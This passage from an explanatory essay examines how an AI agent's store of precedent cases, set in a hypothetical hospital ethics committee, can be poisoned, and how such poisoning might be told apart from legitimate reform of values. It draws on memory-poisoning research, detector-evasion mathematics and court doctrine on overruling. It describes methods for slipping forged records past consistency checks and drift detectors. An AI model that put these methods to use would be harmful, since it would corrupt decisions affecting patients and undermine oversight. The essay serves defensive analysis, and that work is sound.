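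Copies of a bad record are a further problem. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) gives an example of an agent that had repeatedly saved a wrong answer to a question about a user's former surname. Its memory also held a correction, but when the question came up again after 30 more sessions, all five retrieved records were copies of the wrong answer, and the agent repeated it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to cover every discoverable descendant of a bad record, including summaries and rules drawn from it.

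To find the descendants, the hospital needs the kind of case history that Leake and Whitehead proposed. Ding and colleagues use the term "recoverability handle" for the link from a record to the decisions it influenced. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offer any way to undo what a bad record caused.

Even with complete links, recall can spread too far. Every decision at the hospital retrieves five cases, so a stored case is retrieved for about five later decisions on average. Three generations of descendants could include as many as $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ decisions. Most of them may have been right anyway, perhaps because the other four retrieved cases all supported the same decision.

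The hospital could sort these decisions by running each request again, starting with those that used the false case directly. It would remove that case, let the search retrieve a replacement, and repeat the request several times because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the answer stays the same each time, the decision can remain in the store with a note. If it changes, the decision goes back into quarantine, and the hospital repeats the process with the cases that relied on it.

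None of this undoes what has already happened to a patient. If a doctor kept a confidence because of a forged precedent, the person at risk got no warning. But the hospital can at least use the same links to find out which doctors to call.

### Poisoning that passes every check

All of these checks judge one case at a time, so a patient attacker can spread an attack over several cases that each look acceptable. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a consistency check on new records in agents' memories, using a benchmark called *MemPoison*. The check cut the success rate of single false records from 45% to 5%. When the attacker spread the false content over several harmless-looking records, the check cut the success rate only from 52% to 23%.

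*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) mathematically analyzes a slow attack on a simple detector. The detector keeps the average of everything it has accepted. It accepts a new item if the item lies within a distance $r$ of that average, and then updates the average. The attacker keeps submitting items just inside the limit, all on the same side, which moves the average towards something the detector would once have rejected.

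If the detector weights all past items equally and has already seen $m$ of them, each new item moves the average by about $r/m$, so the steps shrink as $m$ grows. If the detector has to follow changing conditions, it gives its past a fixed weight of, say, 400 items, and every step is $r/400$. The table shows how many items the attacker needs if nobody else submits any.

| Distance to move the average | Equal weight for all past items, starting from 400 | Past always weighted as 400 items |
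|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 687 | 400 |
| $2r$ | 2,556 | 800 |
| $3r$ | 7,634 | 1,200 |

A long memory therefore makes the attack exponentially more expensive, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate change.

Kloft and Laskov found two other limits that work even with a short memory. One is a cap on the attacker's share of submissions. If a fraction $\nu$ come from the attacker and the honest ones stay centred on the original average, the two pulls balance at a distance of

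$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\, r.$$

An attacker who makes a tenth of the submissions can move the average by only about $0.11r$, however long the attack lasts, but one who makes half of them can move it by $r$.

The hospital could apply this by limiting how many promoted cases may come from any one ward. It would have to set a separate limit for each kind of question, because a ward with 10% of all cases may well supply every case about threatened former partners. The formula also describes an average, and a precedent store can go wrong in one small area without changing the average much.

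The other limit lets the operator stop the updates once the detector rejects honest items above a set rate, which it starts to do as the average moves. The committee could similarly test a case store by setting aside a few dozen decided cases, never loading them into the store, and having the system decide them again each month. If its answers start to differ from the committee's, the precedents have drifted, even though every new case passed review. The manager must not learn which cases are in the test, because a manager who knew could forge precedents that leave those answers unchanged, and the test would miss them.

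## How can a system tell a justified change of values from poisoning?

A monthly test against the committee's old decisions gives false alarms when the committee changes its mind. Suppose the hospital's store holds 20 old cases, each labelled "warn", in which a 15-year-old asked for contraception and the committee told her parents. The committee later comes to think a doctor should keep the girl's confidence if she understands the advice, and its first decision on this basis enters the store as "keep confidence".

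The manager who fears lawsuits over breached confidences could forge the same record, with the same facts, reason and label. The only difference would be whether the committee had made the decision.

A filter that rejects new cases for contradicting settled ones would stop both. Bayes' rule shows why the contradiction doesn't help to tell them apart:

$$\frac{P(\text{forged}\mid\text{contradicts})}{P(\text{reform}\mid\text{contradicts})} = \frac{P(\text{forged})}{P(\text{reform})}\times\frac{P(\text{contradicts}\mid\text{forged})}{P(\text{contradicts}\mid\text{reform})}.$$

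A reform and a forgery meant to overturn the old cases both contradict them by definition, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If 20 reforms and 10 such forgeries arrive in a year, the filter blocks all 30, including 20 decisions the committee meant to make.

Old errors can also survive without a filter. With a window of five, the vote on the next girl's request is 4 to 1 for telling her parents. If the system stores that answer, 21 cases will support the old view.

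In 1954 a consistency filter would have rejected *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's decision against racially segregated schools. *Brown* overruled *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) and six other precedents, according to the Court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022).

### Why follow past decisions at all?

When to abandon a precedent depends on why anyone should follow it. One reason is that a past decision can be evidence of the right answer. If careful people with enough time and information decided a case, they were probably right, and the same answer is probably right for another case with the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this theoretical authority. This authority weakens when new information appears or the old reasoning turns out to be poor. If a store doesn't record who decided a case, or how, there is little reason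 to treat the decision as evidence.

Another reason is equal treatment. If the committee kept one girl's secret, it seems unfair to expose another in the same position. But this argument fails if the first decision was wrong because, as the encyclopedia puts it, "equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes". The argument is strongest where more than one answer is defensible. When someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Either rule may be acceptable, but a court that has chosen one should treat the next buyer the same way. So a reformer can set equal treatment aside if they think the old answer was wrong, but not if they merely prefer another acceptable answer.

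Another reason to follow past decisions is that people rely on them. This argument is partly circular, since an expectation deserves protection only if the institution already follows its precedents or has some other good reason to do so. The institution can also announce that it will stop following them. Reliance therefore affects how to make a change more than whether to make it. If the hospital decides to disclose more, it should warn patients first and apply the new policy only to what they say afterwards.

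Finally, precedents save effort, because nobody has to argue every question again. This is a reason to leave a tolerable answer alone, but not a seriously harmful one that affects patients every week. Predictability is a similarly limited reason. According to the encyclopedia, it can justify following some wrong decisions, but courts have to weigh it against how bad each decision is.

At first there is almost no reason to follow a forged precedent, since nobody considered the case and no patient received that treatment. But patients' reliance on it can create one. If the hospital follows the forgery for a year, patients may start confiding in doctors because of it, and the hospital would then owe them notice before changing back.

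### Two overrulings with the same form

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that made sodomy a crime. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), it overruled *Bowers* and struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. In *Dobbs* (2022), it overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The opinions in *Lawrence* and *Dobbs* have much in common.

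| | *Lawrence* on *Bowers* | *Dobbs* on *Roe* |
|---|---|---|
| Justices who joined the majority opinion | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| A sixth Justice agreed only with the result | yes | yes |
| Majority's view of the history in the old opinion | overstated | ignored or misstated |
| Majority's view of later decisions | they had eroded its foundations | they had dropped much of its reasoning |
| Majority's view of reliance | none that counted against overruling | no concrete reliance |
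| Age of the precedent | 17 years | 49 years |

Many people think one of these overrulings was right and the other a grave mistake, but they disagree about which. A test based only on the features in the table would have trouble approving one and rejecting the other.

Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in his dissent in *Lawrence*. He listed three conditions that the majority seemed to use for overruling a precedent: later decisions had eroded it, critics had attacked it persistently, and people had not relied on it. He wrote that *Roe* met them "to at least the same degree". He also complained that the Court had treated fierce opposition to *Roe* as a reason to keep it in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), but treated criticism of *Bowers* as a reason to overrule it in *Lawrence*.

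*Roe* had stood much longer than *Bowers*, and *Casey* had reaffirmed its central holding. A rule that protected old and reaffirmed precedents would have favoured *Roe* over *Bowers*. But it would also have protected *Plessy*, which was 58 years old and which a line of later cases had followed. A good overruling doesn't need new circumstances either. In 1943 the Court held that schools couldn't force pupils to salute the flag against their beliefs, overruling a decision only three years old. According to the majority in *Dobbs*, nothing had changed in those three years except that the Court had recognised its mistake.

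People disagree about *Lawrence* and *Dobbs* mostly over substance. The *Dobbs* majority said abortion differs from the sexual conduct in *Lawrence* because it destroys what *Roe* had called "potential life". Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), dissenting in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, said *Roe* and *Casey* had protected the liberty and equality of women for half a century. Choosing between these positions requires a moral or constitutional judgement, which a comparison of ages, votes and citations can't supply.

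### How courts limit the power to overrule

From the late nineteenth century until 1966, Britain's highest court could not depart from its own decisions. Its judges thought certainty justified the occasional injustice, but they avoided precedents they disliked by distinguishing them on weak grounds. Reed (2023) explains in *Departing from Precedent* that this practice itself damaged certainty and consistency. A language model might similarly evade precedents in a case store that nobody can correct, because it can nearly always find some difference between two cases.

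The House of Lords (1966) changed the rule in a Practice Statement. It said it would treat its past decisions as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". It would consider the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

The UK Supreme Court inherited this rule and does not overrule a decision merely because the present judges would have decided it differently. Otherwise, a second panel could replace one reasonable view with another, a third could change it back, and no question would be settled for good.

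Procedure helps as well. Anyone who wants the court to depart from a precedent must say so when asking for permission to appeal. If the court agrees to hear the case, more judges sit on it than the usual five of twelve. This reduces the risk that the result depends on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose seven of the twelve support a precedent and five would overrule it. If chance picks a panel of five, the chance that most of its members favour overruling is

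$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{7}{2}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{7}{1}+\binom{5}{5}}{\binom{12}{5}}=\frac{246}{792}\approx 0.31.$$

The chance falls to 16% with nine judges and to zero with all twelve. The hospital has the same reason to put a change of policy to its whole committee rather than to whichever members attend that week.

The US Supreme Court relies more on a list of considerations. In *Dobbs* it discussed five: the nature of the earlier error, the quality of the reasoning, whether the rule was workable, its effect on other areas of law, and how far people had relied on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has also asked for a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", beyond disagreement with the earlier reasoning. The legal scholar Michael Gentithes argues that recent decisions have weakened this requirement by treating poor reasoning as enough to overrule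 a precedent.

Lists like this one set out the factors judges should discuss without determining what they conclude. For example, Reed says the UK court is slower to reconsider an old precedent because more people are likely to have relied on it, while Gentithes finds that the US court gives older precedents less weight because of their age. A language model with the same list could write a respectable argument for keeping or discarding almost any case.

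### Why no outcome settles the question

An AI agent can use contradictions to correct its memory of facts, because one of the conflicting records eventually proves right. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested an agent that adjusts its confidence in a belief as evidence arrives. On a set of contradictory and outdated facts, it scored 100, against 67 for a memory that kept only the latest statement. But the method helped only when each observation came with an estimate of its source's reliability.

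It is hard to say what that estimate would measure for a question of value. A thermometer is reliable if its readings match the temperature, but to rate how reliably a committee member judges questions about teenagers' secrets, the hospital would already need to know which secrets doctors should keep. For the same reason, MemGauge's idealised check doesn't help here.

Some parts of a value judgement can be checked. *Bowers* had relied on the claim that laws against homosexual conduct had ancient roots, and the *Lawrence* majority disputed this using old statutes and legal treatises. Similarly, the hospital can find out whether girls stop coming for advice when doctors tell their parents. If they do, that counts against telling the parents, but someone still has to weigh it against the parents' interest in knowing.

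Researchers who study changing data have tried to separate natural change from attacks, with some success on images. *USAD* (2026) compared a harmless change, a new collection of ordinary photographs, with images altered to fool a classifier. Each of its two statistics detected more than 99.5% of the altered batches while raising false alarms on only 1% of the harmless ones. But a forged case written in the committee's own style need not leave traces in its text the way those alterations do in the pixels.

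Results are less encouraging when records arrive over time. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports on a detector that monitors the predictions of a security system for connected devices and raises an alarm when they change. Few of its alarms coincided with poisoning. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) showed the opposite failure. They constructed data streams that change without setting off common detectors.

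*LargeMonitor* (2026) asks a large model what kind of change has occurred. The options include a new class of object, a new setting, corrupted data and noise. This worked better than fixed rules, but those categories describe causes, and a change of values can have an innocent cause and still be a mistake.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) suggests a more useful clue. An attacker's changes depend on the system under attack because they are designed to defeat it, whereas most natural change would happen anyway. If attitudes to teenagers' privacy have really changed, there should be signs elsewhere, such as new professional guidance or similar decisions at other hospitals. Courts look for such signs. The *Lawrence* majority noted that the number of states with sodomy laws had fallen from 25 to 13 since *Bowers*, and that courts in five states had declined to follow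 it. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court abandoned a 1985 precedent that had left doctors to judge how much to tell patients about risks. Reed explains that it did so partly because patients had come to expect more information.

Outside support shows only that opinion has changed, possibly for the worse, and the first hospital to adopt a good reform may have no such support. An attacker can also disguise poisoning as part of a real change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attacks that make a system respond to genuine change too slowly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. For example, when the committee starts keeping the secrets of 15-year-olds who understand the advice, the manager could add invented cases extending this to 12-year-olds who don't.

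### Four tests for a new precedent

The hospital could test a new precedent by comparing it with old cases or written principles, asking people to judge it afresh, or checking the procedure that produced it.

Checking new cases for agreement with old ones catches slips, such as a clerk's wrong label on a routine case, but it misses any forgery that repeats an old error. Someone who wanted to block the reform could invent ten more cases in which the committee told the parents. All ten would pass the check, and they would make the committee's real decision look even more out of place.

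Written principles let a system accept a reform that the old cases contradict and reject crude forgeries, such as a case in which a doctor reveals a diagnosis out of curiosity. They are a poor guide in the disputes that matter most. *Lawrence* and *Dobbs* both depended on the meaning of "liberty" in the same clause of the US Constitution, and the official summary of *Dobbs* states that the term "alone provides little guidance". To get a forged case past such a principle, a forger only has to write the case's reason in the principle's vocabulary. Dash and colleagues point out that a planted memory worded as a plausible policy looks just like a legitimate one when it arrives.

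A fresh judgement by people who don't see the stored label exposes both false labels and old decisions that people now reject. But it can't catch an error that the reviewers share. *Bowers* was itself a fresh judgement, by five Justices to four. An attacker can also influence who the reviewers are, or keep submitting similar cases until a sympathetic group reviews one. Even without an attacker, a change of reviewers can change the answer. The dissenters in *Dobbs*, quoted in the National Women's Law Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, said the result came about because "the composition of this Court has changed".

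The fourth test is whether the people entitled to make the decision made it, by the proper procedure. In the contraception case, the committee's minutes would settle this. The committee's reform passes the test and the manager's forgery fails, even if the two records are identical. Dash and colleagues similarly conclude that a planted policy can be detected only by comparing it with what the agent is authorised to store. Louck's method fixes a record's origin on arrival, so an attacker can't change the origin by rewording the content.

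This test can separate poisoning from a change of values because poisoning depends on how a record got into the store, but it doesn't assess whether the change is justified. *Plessy*, *Brown*, *Roe* and *Dobbs* all pass the test because they came from the same authorised court. A nurse who sees that an old policy is cruel before the committee does will fail it until she persuades the committee.

An attacker can also work through the proper procedure. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that writes its own security rules after it observes an attack. After a genuine attack, it writes a rule that blocks such attacks but also causes a lasting loss of service. The attacker never touches the defence's memory. The manager could do much the same to the committee by presenting real cases, but only those in which a warning turned out badly. The members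 might then honestly vote to keep more confidences, and the minutes would be accurate. To guard against this, the committee would have to choose for itself which cases to review, including warnings that went well.

### How the Oversight Board treats its own precedents

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, combines several of these tests. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. They don't strictly bind later panels, so the Board can change its mind without a formal power to overrule. In at least one published decision, the Board listed its most relevant earlier decisions first among its authorities, so readers can check whether it followed them.

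A panel's draft decision goes to every Board member before it becomes final, and a majority of the whole Board can send the case to a new panel. This provides some of the same protection as the UK court's larger panels. The Board publishes its decisions with reasons, and may include the views of members who disagreed. Meta must carry out each decision unless doing so could break the law, and must consider applying it to identical posts in a parallel context. Each decision therefore applies much more narrowly than it would in a system that retrieves the most similar cases.

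Changing the charter requires a majority of the trustees who oversee the Board's funding, a majority of the Board, and Meta's agreement. But the Board judges posts by Meta's own policies and values. If Meta rewrites a policy, decisions made under the old one lose much of their persuasive force, even though nobody has overruled them and every record in the Board's archive is genuine.
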